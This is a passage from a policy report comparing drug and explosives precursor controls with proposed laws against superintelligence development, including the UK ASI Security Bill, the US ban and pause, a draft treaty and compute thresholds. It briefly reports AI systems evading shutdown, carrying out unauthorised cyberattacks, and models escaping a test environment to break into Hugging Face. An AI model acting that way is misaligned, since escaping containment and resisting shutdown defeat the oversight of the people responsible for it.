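| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |

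The proportion of arrested people who had used methamphetamine also fell by 55%, but there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The timing makes it fairly safe to attribute the drop in methamphetamine use and hospital admissions to the closure, because the change was large and abrupt. If hospitals had only changed how they recorded drug cases, admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana would probably have fallen too, but they did not.

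It is much less clear that the criminal offences contributed. The DEA cut off the supply with an administrative power against registered companies, so it did not have to prove to a jury what anyone knew or had reasonable cause to believe. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a systematic review of 26 studies, found that none examined enforcement in any depth. The studies also treated each law as a single package, so nobody knows whether the record-keeping, the inspections or the threat of prison made the difference.

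### Successive federal rules

In 2003, James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu tested whether methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in three western states dropped below their existing trend after each of four federal rules took effect.

| Rule | What it newly controlled | Change in admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk | Down 35% (California only) |
| 1995 | Products with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Down 48% to 71% |
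| 1996 | Products that combined ephedrine with other ingredients | None detected |
| 1997 | Products containing pseudoephedrine | Down 25% to 77% |

Producers adapted as new rules came in. When bulk powder became hard to buy, they bought tablets, and when ephedrine tablets became hard to buy, they turned to pseudoephedrine. The 1996 rule probably failed because large producers hardly used the products it covered.

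Reuter and Caulkins (2003) thought the findings plausible but checked them against other evidence in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, an editorial published with the study. The other evidence gave the most support to the 1995 result. Among men arrested in San Diego, for instance, the share testing positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. The 1989 result was more doubtful, because hospital emergency visits involving heroin and marijuana fell by about a third at around the same time. The United States and Colombia had just begun a campaign against cocaine traffickers, and whatever reduced the harm from other drugs may also have reduced the harm from methamphetamine. After the 1997 rule, use among arrestees fell in only one of the five cities where it was highest.

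They also objected that the study measured the size of the initial effect, but the benefit depends on how long the effect lasts. Cunningham and Liu themselves reported that the effects had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months. The burdens, such as paperwork for honest firms and fewer remedies for people with colds, may continue indefinitely.

The sources disagree in places. For the 1997 rule, Reuter and Caulkins give a fall of 38% to 61%, while Giommoni and colleagues report 25% to 77% from the same study. The review also reports that admissions were still below their old level eight years after the rule, in 2005, so this finding cannot come from a paper published in 2003.

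Giommoni and colleagues counted 37 interventions and judged 14 effective. They did not calculate an average effect because the laws and the measures varied too much. Seven of the studies had a high risk that some other event had influenced the results. Much of the evidence also comes from one team, since James Cunningham led twelve of the studies they reviewed.

### Where the production went

In the 2000s, American states began to restrict pharmacy sales of cold medicine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares states that introduced these rules at different times and estimates that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. It finds no change in price, consumption or arrests.

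Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a doctor's prescription for pseudoephedrine. In *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) compared Mississippi with a weighted mixture of other places, chiefly Tennessee, the District of Columbia, Missouri and Kentucky. Over two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the comparison. The researchers repeated the comparison for every other state as a placebo test, and none showed so large an effect. They used seizures to measure how many laboratories existed, which assumes that police looked equally hard throughout. The price of methamphetamine did not change, however, so users could probably buy it as easily as before.

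Freylejer and Orr, whose 2023 study the review summarises, estimated that state restrictions raised the cost of producing the drug domestically by 114% to 190%. Imports from Mexico rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% near the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the places furthest from it. This shift to imports removed 62% to 83% of the price rise that the restrictions would otherwise have caused. The Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009 with no measurable benefit, apparently because organised groups bought their ingredients in neighbouring countries.

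Mexico then imposed its own controls, the first in 2005. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, reports from monthly data that the most potent form of methamphetamine, which producers make from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, afterwards fell by 62% in the samples that American police seized. But producers could also start from another chemical, phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), and they learned to use it well. DEA figures reproduced in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* show that between 2007 and 2015 purity rose from 56% to 92%, while the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66.

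When governments restricted P2P too, chemists made alpha-phenylacetoacetonitrile, which converts easily into P2P and was not on the lists. They made it only to avoid the restriction, whereas embryo models fell outside the 14-day limit by accident.

### Cocaine and fentanyl

Cocaine refiners seem to have had fewer alternatives. After the 1989 rules restricted potassium permanganate, American production and exports of a close substitute, sodium permanganate, surged. Regulators added it to the list in 2006. The price of cocaine then doubled and the number of Americans who reported using it in the past year fell by 32%, with little sign of recovery five to eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues call findings like these remarkable and want further confirmation. If a shortage of American permanganate disrupted production in South America, cocaine markets in other countries should have shown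 the effects too, but researchers have yet to check.

The evidence on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is more recent and less certain. China controlled all fentanyl-related substances in 2019, and production for the American market is now concentrated in Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Chinese companies went on selling the precursors. Deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that a shortage may explain much of the fall. Their co-authors include Reuter and Caulkins, who had been cautious in 2003.

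Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the fentanyl supply shock was "likely linked" to tighter Chinese controls on precursors. The DEA's 2025 assessment, quoted in Dailyfly's *DEA Report Finds Fentanyl Purity Falling, But no Less Dangerous*, supports this. It reports that purity fell throughout 2024, that many producers in Mexico struggled to get ingredients, and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary. It does not prove that the controls caused the fall in overdose deaths.

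*Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, finds that the total volume of precursor shipments has been broadly stable since 2020, although the routes, companies and chemicals have all changed. If so, a shortage of fentanyl ingredients may have coincided with larger shipments for other drugs.

### Explosives precursors in Britain

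Britain's Poisons Act 1972, as amended, controls bomb-making ingredients. Since 2014 members of the public have needed a Home Office licence to acquire, possess or use certain chemicals above a stated concentration. The limit for hydrogen peroxide is 12%, so ordinary hair bleach needs no licence. Possession without a licence carries up to two years in prison, and the prosecutor need not prove any plan to build a bomb. Retailers must report suspicious transactions, as American chemical wholesalers must.

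Nobody seems to have measured whether the licensing has prevented attacks, and it would be hard to do. Bombings are so rare in Britain that a fall from two a year to one could easily be chance. Individual cases show possible ways around such controls. The brothers behind the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017 asked friends and relatives to order ingredients for them online. American methamphetamine makers similarly pay groups of people to buy cold medicine in small amounts, a practice called "smurfing". In Norway, before Britain's scheme began, Anders Breivik set up a farming business so that his order for tonnes of fertiliser would look like a farmer's.

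### Do AI chips meet the same conditions?

The chemical controls worked best where a few firms supplied the ingredient, producers had no ready substitute and sellers could recognise a suspicious purchase. Advanced AI chips meet some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Where chemicals met it | Where they did not | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | The two firms closed in 1995 | Foreign chemical companies | Met |
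| No ready substitute | Permanganate for cocaine, after 2006 | P2P for methamphetamine | Met in the short term, then less each year |
| Visible purchases | Large wholesale orders | Smurfing | Large orders are visible, but their purpose is not |

Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading ones, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. This supply is more concentrated than the ephedrine trade ever was. The main alternative for buyers in China is Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Its capacity may have grown since, just as Mexican laboratories grew when American ones closed.

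Substitutes are a bigger problem. In October 2022 the United States restricted chip exports to China using technical thresholds, and Nvidia soon offered the H800, a chip with connections slow enough to stay within the limits. The H800 was similar to a designer precursor, though it was legal and sold openly. Washington restricted it a year later, but by then Chinese firms had bought many of them, and one of these firms, DeepSeek, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

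Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that trend, a project that a chip shortage stops today would need an eighth of the compute two years later.

Sellers can hardly overlook an order for a hundred thousand chips, and a data centre that uses them needs as much electricity as a town. Smaller purchases are easier to hide. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia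 chips. Developers can also rent chips in another country without moving any hardware.

The American test of "reasonable cause to believe" would help little here, even with honest suppliers. It works against a wholesaler who supplies a small corner shop with far more cold medicine than its customers could use. A large order for chips looks like ordinary business, so the seller has no reason to believe that the buyer will break the law. Breivik's fertiliser purchase raised the same problem, although he had to pose as a farmer and a chip buyer would need no such cover.

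Chips also last for years, whereas a methamphetamine laboratory uses up its ephedrine with each batch, which is why closing two suppliers reduced purity so quickly. A company that already has its chips can go on training for years after sales stop, so a supply offence would have to take effect before the company had bought enough. It would come too late for the prosecutor in the opening example, because the company in that case had already installed its chips.

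The harms of methamphetamine and superintelligence also differ. When methamphetamine became scarce in California for eighteen months, fewer people went to hospital, and the market's later recovery did not undo that benefit. Superintelligence would need only one successful developer, so a control that stopped three-quarters of developers, as Mississippi's did with small methamphetamine laboratories, might prevent no harm. An eighteen-month delay would be valuable mainly if governments or researchers used the time to make the eventual system safer or to agree on a lasting ban.

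## What do current proposals to criminalise precursor AI development say?

Stopping the sale of chips would not affect a company that already has them, so campaigners have drafted offences that apply to the developer. The most detailed are in the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in Washington with the same aim.

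The section numbers below come from the full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI published before Sobel introduced the bill. In September, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quoted a definition of superintelligence that differs from the draft's by one word, so the introduced text is probably very close to the draft.

### What the British bill counts as superintelligence

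The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, get round or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The system does not have to be cleverer than people in general. The draft also defines an AI system broadly, as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers have not fully specified. Adaptive malware that could shut down police control rooms across the country might therefore qualify, although few people would call it superintelligent. The same program might stop qualifying if the police improved their defences, because the definition depends on what the system could do to its opponents.

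Sobel has also proposed a separate amendment with a different definition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

The bill also attaches legal consequences to three kinds of precursor, which the Home Secretary would specify in regulations:

- Precursor resources are measurable inputs, and the regulations must include compute. Suppliers would have to keep records and report to the government.
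- Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a model is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A model has one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
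- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The only one the draft names is automated AI research and development, and pursuing it would carry up to life imprisonment.

### Developing superintelligence, or helping to develop it

The main offence, in section 7, is to "intentionally engage in activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of," a superintelligence, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must confiscate the models, data and hardware involved and normally have them destroyed.

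The intentional version resembles section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, but section 7(2) of the draft removes much of difficulty 2, proof of intent. It provides that activities designed to facilitate superintelligence include activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. Suppose a security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks unaided, so that the company can find and fix weak points. Even if the company has never thought about superintelligence, on the draft's wording it has engaged in activities designed to facilitate it, because it set out to improve a listed skill.

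Under section 7(3), it is no defence that the company intended its work to produce benefits, followed an industry code, or did the work alongside research for other purposes. A court that thought this too harsh might interpret the offence as requiring an intention to bring superintelligence closer, but section 7(2) offers little support for that reading.

The reckless version is wider still. English criminal law normally treats people as reckless only if they foresaw the risk they were taking. Under section 8, a developer who never thought about the risk could be guilty, because it would be enough that the risk was substantial and the developer failed to give it "due consideration". Section 8 also presumes a substantial risk where the developer's activities have led to, or are materially connected with, a material improvement in a precursor skill. Breaking the official rules on precautions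 would establish reckless disregard if the breach is materially connected with the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

If tests of a newly trained model show that it can break into networks that the previous model could not, the prosecutor does not have to prove that the training run might have led to superintelligence, because the improvement raises the presumption. If the developer had also skipped a compulsory check for attack code in its training data, the jury could infer reckless disregard from that, so a breach that carries only a fine on its own could provide most of the case for a life sentence. The developer would then need evidence that it had weighed the risk properly and that a reasonable company would have gone ahead.

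The rule about broken precautions expressly allows evidence to the contrary, but the presumption of substantial risk does not. A court might therefore decide that the presumption cannot be rebutted. A developer would then be unable to call experts to testify that a model that had become better at hacking was still nowhere near superintelligence.

Section 13 defines "material improvement" as an increase in ability that an expert would consider meaningful, but only "for the purposes of this section". Sections 7 and 8, which carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, use the phrase without defining it. The draft also doesn't set a baseline. If the baseline is the untrained model, nearly every large training run produces a material improvement in some ability. If it is the best model already on the market, only the leading companies are at risk of liability.

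### Precautions and automated research

Section 13 requires the Home Secretary to make regulations setting out the precautions developers must take to avoid materially improving precursor skills. The regulations must cover filtering training data, using training methods that do not reward the forbidden behaviour, and dealing with other abilities that could transfer to a precursor skill. For example, a developer might have to remove working attack code from its data and never reward the model during training for breaking into a test network.

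Anyone who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. This is a breach-of-duty offence, and the prosecutor does not have to prove any purpose or that a skill improved. The penalty is a fine, and ministers would set the maximum in regulations.

Ministers would also decide most of what the offence covers through regulations that take effect unless Parliament votes them down. To balance this, the draft requires the Home Secretary to publish an assessment before making them, explaining which threats the precautions address, how each precaution reduces the risk, and why they go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review it at least every six months. There is a good case for rules that ministers can update quickly, because Parliament took until 2008 to replace the definition of an embryo that cloning had made obsolete in the 1990s.

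The much more severe section 14 makes it an offence to "intentionally engage in activities falling within the description of" a precursor accelerant, with the same penalties as section 7. The description of automated AI research covers almost everything AI engineers do, from forming hypotheses and training models to designing chips, but only where AI systems work with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

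An engineer who has already settled on a method and asks a coding assistant to write the training script commits no offence, but one who sets up a team of AI agents to find a better training method over the weekend and reads their results on Monday probably does. Whether the work is lawful depends on human approval, which companies can record and inspectors can check. But a company could comply with the wording by having someone click "approve" two hundred times a day without reading the plans.

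Under section 14, the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone wanted superintelligence or that the research brought it closer. The section is therefore closest to a fixed-limit offence, although it describes the limit in words, not numbers. Purpose could still matter, because the draft defines an accelerant as an "objective", in this case enabling AI systems to do research. A court might acquit an engineer who merely used an automated research tool that somebody else had built. But that objective would be far easier to prove than an ambition to build superintelligence, because a project to automate research needs staff, software and a budget.

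The draft also contains some incorrect cross-references. Section 20 sets the fine for an offence under "section 13(7)", but that subsection is about reviewing the Home Secretary's assessment, and the offence is in section 13(9). Section 18 refers to section 14(1), though section 14 has no subsections. An English judge might well correct these errors, but the ricin case in Georgia collapsed over a similar mistake.

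The Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the scheme meant to encourage companies to report accidental breaches. For up to three months, a company that discovered an unexpected skill in its model would therefore risk prosecution by reporting it.

### Monitoring compute without limiting it

Section 12 would allow the Home Secretary to designate large suppliers of compute, such as cloud companies. Designated suppliers would have to record their customers, how much compute each receives and, if they know it, what it is for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its compute for an offence under the Act. Failure to comply would carry a civil penalty. These rules resemble the American ones on listed chemicals and would be just as weak against orders that look like ordinary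 business.

The draft uses "compute" to mean the capacity of AI chips to perform calculations, not the number of calculations in a training run, and it creates no offence of exceeding a given amount. A developer that took the required precautions, kept people in charge of the research and avoided improving the listed skills could carry out a run a thousand times larger than any before it without breaking the rules, whereas a much smaller run that taught a model to hack could lead to a life sentence.

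Section 26 may be more useful than any of the offences for stopping a company that has installed its chips but not started its training run. It allows the Home Secretary to issue a suspension notice where there is reason to believe that someone has broken the Act or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Section 29 allows an emergency direction if a model's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level, even if no breach is likely. A direction can last six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it. Ignoring either order carries up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The DEA also used an administrative power to close the two ephedrine suppliers in 1995.

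### Who in the company would be guilty

Under section 22, an individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for someone else's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, is also guilty of that offence. This covers the chief executive and could also cover the technician who connected the servers.

Individuals have a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might contribute to an offence, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Because all three are required, a junior engineer who realised what her employer was doing and tried to stop it would fail on the second. She would have to rely on separate whistleblower protections, which the Home Secretary has yet to write. Companies cannot use the defence. The draft does not specify whether "show" places a legal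 or only an evidential burden on the accused.

Under the draft Act, an offence occurs only if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work happens in the United Kingdom. A British-owned company with all its staff and data centres in Texas would not be covered, although it might be if its directors ran the project from London. The draft would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

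### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on 3 September 2026 that they would introduce their bill, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He introduced S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

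The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Many people would say that existing chatbots already match human performance on a broad range of tasks. The press release for the bill's introduction, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the American government, a criterion close to the British definition.

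The bill's own precursor rules would bar anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding a superintelligence or any system showing warning signs of one, according to the Hong Kong news report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (HK01). The warning signs include evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of weapons of mass destruction, and self-improvement. Because ownership is enough, the ban works like a possession offence. It would avoid any argument about what a general-purpose model is for, because the test is what the model does.

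According to The Standard, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not deploy any they had not yet released. This is a fixed-limit offence and the closest existing proposal to an offence of training beyond specified parameters.

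Because the pause also bans modifying systems, a student who downloaded a published model above the threshold and adapted it on a single computer, using very little compute, would apparently break the law. The pause would last until the department was staffed, which would depend partly on a president who might not want the department. After the pause, companies would need federal authorisation to develop advanced models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Ignoring that requirement would be a breach-of-duty offence.

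Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the law recklessly. HK01 reports that other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government could dissolve a company and seize its assets, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". They describe the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the 2004 legislation set a minimum of 25 years for offences involving atomic weapons, as it did for possessing smallpox.

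According to the sponsors' summary, these penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. The United States has no general federal offence of attempt, so attempts are crimes only under statutes that specifically include them. An attempt to break the pause would be far easier to prove than an attempt to build superintelligence, because the company's own plans would show that it meant to pass 10^25 operations. "Circumvent" could cover a developer that divided one run into several smaller ones. It is less clear how a penalty for recklessness would apply to attempts, which normally require intention.

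Two other American bills take narrower approaches. In March 2026 Sanders proposed halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). His bill would have restricted one input to AI development and left existing data centres alone. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit to federal testing. Congress Docket gives its threshold as more than 10^26 operations, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Hawley's bill and both of Sanders's bills went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

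### A draft treaty with a ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It sets the lowest limits of any of these proposals. States would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23, and would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is about 20 times the proposed limit for a training run.

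The agreement supports the ceiling with a limit on hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a facility monitored by inspectors. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, a hidden cluster of that size would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need roughly two years to reach the ceiling. Inspectors would therefore have a long time to find anyone who tried to exceed the ceiling this way.

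A treaty binds governments, so each country would have to pass its own criminal law to bind engineers. The draft treaty sets a threshold that an offence could use, but leaves the fault element and penalty to each country.

### Thresholds already in law

Three statutes already set thresholds for training compute, but none makes it a crime to exceed them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can also argue that the model does not pose such risks despite its size.

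California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

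These are breach-of-duty rules with non-criminal penalties. Unlike the 14-day limit on embryo research, which requires embryologists to stop, the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations let AI developers continue once they have done the paperwork and the tests. Citing these statutes as precedents for a criminal limit would therefore be misleading, though they do show that legislators are willing to write a number of operations into law.

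| Provision | Conduct | Fault | Compute threshold | Maximum penalty | Status | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill, section 7(1)(a) | Activities designed to develop or facilitate superintelligence | Intention | None | Life; for companies, the greater of £18m and 10% of turnover | Before the Commons | Intent-based preparation |
| UK bill, section 7(1)(b) | Activities that risk the same result | Reckless disregard | None | As above | Before the Commons | Nearest to breach of duty |
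| UK bill, section 13 | Failing to take official precautions | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | None | Fine set by regulations | Before the Commons | Breach of duty |
| UK bill, section 14 | Pursuing automated AI research | Intention to do the activity | None | As section 7 | Before the Commons | Fixed limit, in words |
| US ban on precursor systems | Developing, owning or funding a system with warning signs | Recklessness, for prison | None | 20 years; dissolution for companies | In committee | Possession and tool |
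| US pause | Training or modifying an advanced system | Recklessness, for prison | 10^25 | As above | In committee | Fixed limit |
| Hawley's bill | Avoiding federal testing | Not specified in the summaries | 10^26 | At least $1m a day, with no stated maximum | In committee | Breach of duty |
| Draft treaty | Training above the ceiling | Left to each state | 10^24 | Left to each state | Draft | Fixed limit |
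| EU AI Act | Failing to notify, test or report | Intention or negligence | 10^25 | The greater of €15m and 3% of turnover | In force | Breach of duty, not criminal |
| California, SB 53 | Failing to publish or report | None | 10^26 | $1m for each violation | In force | Breach of duty, civil |
| New York, RAISE Act | Failing to publish or report | None | 10^26 | $1m, then $3m | From January 2027 | Breach of duty, civil |

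### The British government's refusal

Sobel argued for the bill in the Commons on the grounds that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control, and that building one in Britain would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He had argued for a ban since at least December 2025, when LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) set out his plan to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. He presents the bill mainly as a way to make ministers confront the threat before Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He says he is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules.

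Ministers refused to support the bill on the day he introduced it, though they were "exploring" narrower measures against national-security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government has also rejected a "kill switch" for use in an AI emergency (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

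Burnham has since come much closer to Sobel's diagnosis. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails he wants other countries to agree on, which cover control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. None of them is a ban, but section 14 would criminalise automated AI research, the development he warned about. A government that believed the warning could enact a version of that section, probably with a lower maximum sentence, without adopting the rest of the bill.

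Few private members' bills become law, because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. The Commons listed this one for its second reading on 13 November 2026. According to Mondaq, it was unlikely to get much further without the government's support. It must pass before the session ends, probably in spring 2027.

### Support and opposition in America

Some people who build AI systems support the American bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that companies should not gamble on it. It also reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Their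 endorsement carries some weight because the bill could end their careers or those of their colleagues, but it is not evidence that the offences would work.

The sharpest objection is that the bill would criminalise people for running existing systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The sponsors do say in their release that models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research. In July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

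Casar would probably accept the description, because he said the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities. But someone whose lawful model becomes illegal when the Act comes into force needs to know what to do with it. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect companies to repair their models before facing prosecution. A criminal statute would have to set a deadline for those repairs and protect anyone who met it from prosecution. The British bill has a similar problem, since many models already have some of the four precursor skills, but it penalises improving those skills, not owning a model that has them.

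Opponents also argue that slowing American companies would help foreign competitors. An executive order by President Trump rejects requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models. The sponsors respond that the ban should be worldwide, and the bill would direct the United States to seek this through treaties and export controls. That would do little to help American companies in the years before other countries agree.

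The bill's prospects improved on 3 November, when the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, according to HK01. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, urged the party to make the pause and the ban its first priority. The bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even if the new Congress passed them, Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in each house.

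## Which parameters could the offence be written on?

The American pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, while the British draft contains no number and relies on descriptions of skills and research. An offence of training beyond specified parameters could be based on four main things: the compute used to train a model, the compute used to train an existing model further, what a model can do in tests, and the method or purpose of the work. The drink-drive limit works because a machine can measure the alcohol in a driver's breath, and because the driver can decide beforehand not to drink. Similarly, someone other than the accused must be able to check whether a developer has crossed a limit on AI training, and the developer must be able to tell before starting whether it will do so.

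### Counting the operations

The fullest official method is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how a company can work out whether it has reached the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The company multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time in seconds

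Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at half that speed, would perform 10^25 operations in two million seconds, or about 23 days. The company knows how many chips it has, and the manufacturer publishes their top speed. The share of that speed achieved, which engineers call utilisation, is harder to determine, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another and sometimes fail. A company that assumes 50% when the true figure is 40% will overstate its compute by a quarter.

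The number of training operations can also be estimated without information about the hardware. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per internal value for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 3.8 billion internal values and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text needs 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 operations, or about 7.5 × 10^22. This method works only for models that use all their internal values on every token.

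Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, recommend requiring companies to report both figures, since a large gap between them could point to a mistake or a false report. They warn that no standard method covers every model design. By October 2026, the Commission had still not asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated that month).

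The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, which is good enough for a reporting duty but awkward for criminal liability. Under a criminal limit of 10^25, a company that estimated 8 × 10^24 might have used 1.04 × 10^25 and be guilty. It could be sure of its innocence only if its estimate was below about 7.7 × 10^24, and a prosecutor relying on the same kind of estimate could be sure of guilt only above about 1.4 × 10^25. British prosecutors had the same problem with breath tests. The limit was 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, but for many years they did not normally charge anyone who measured below 40. An AI statute could leave a similar margin, and require companies to keep chip logs to make the margin smaller.

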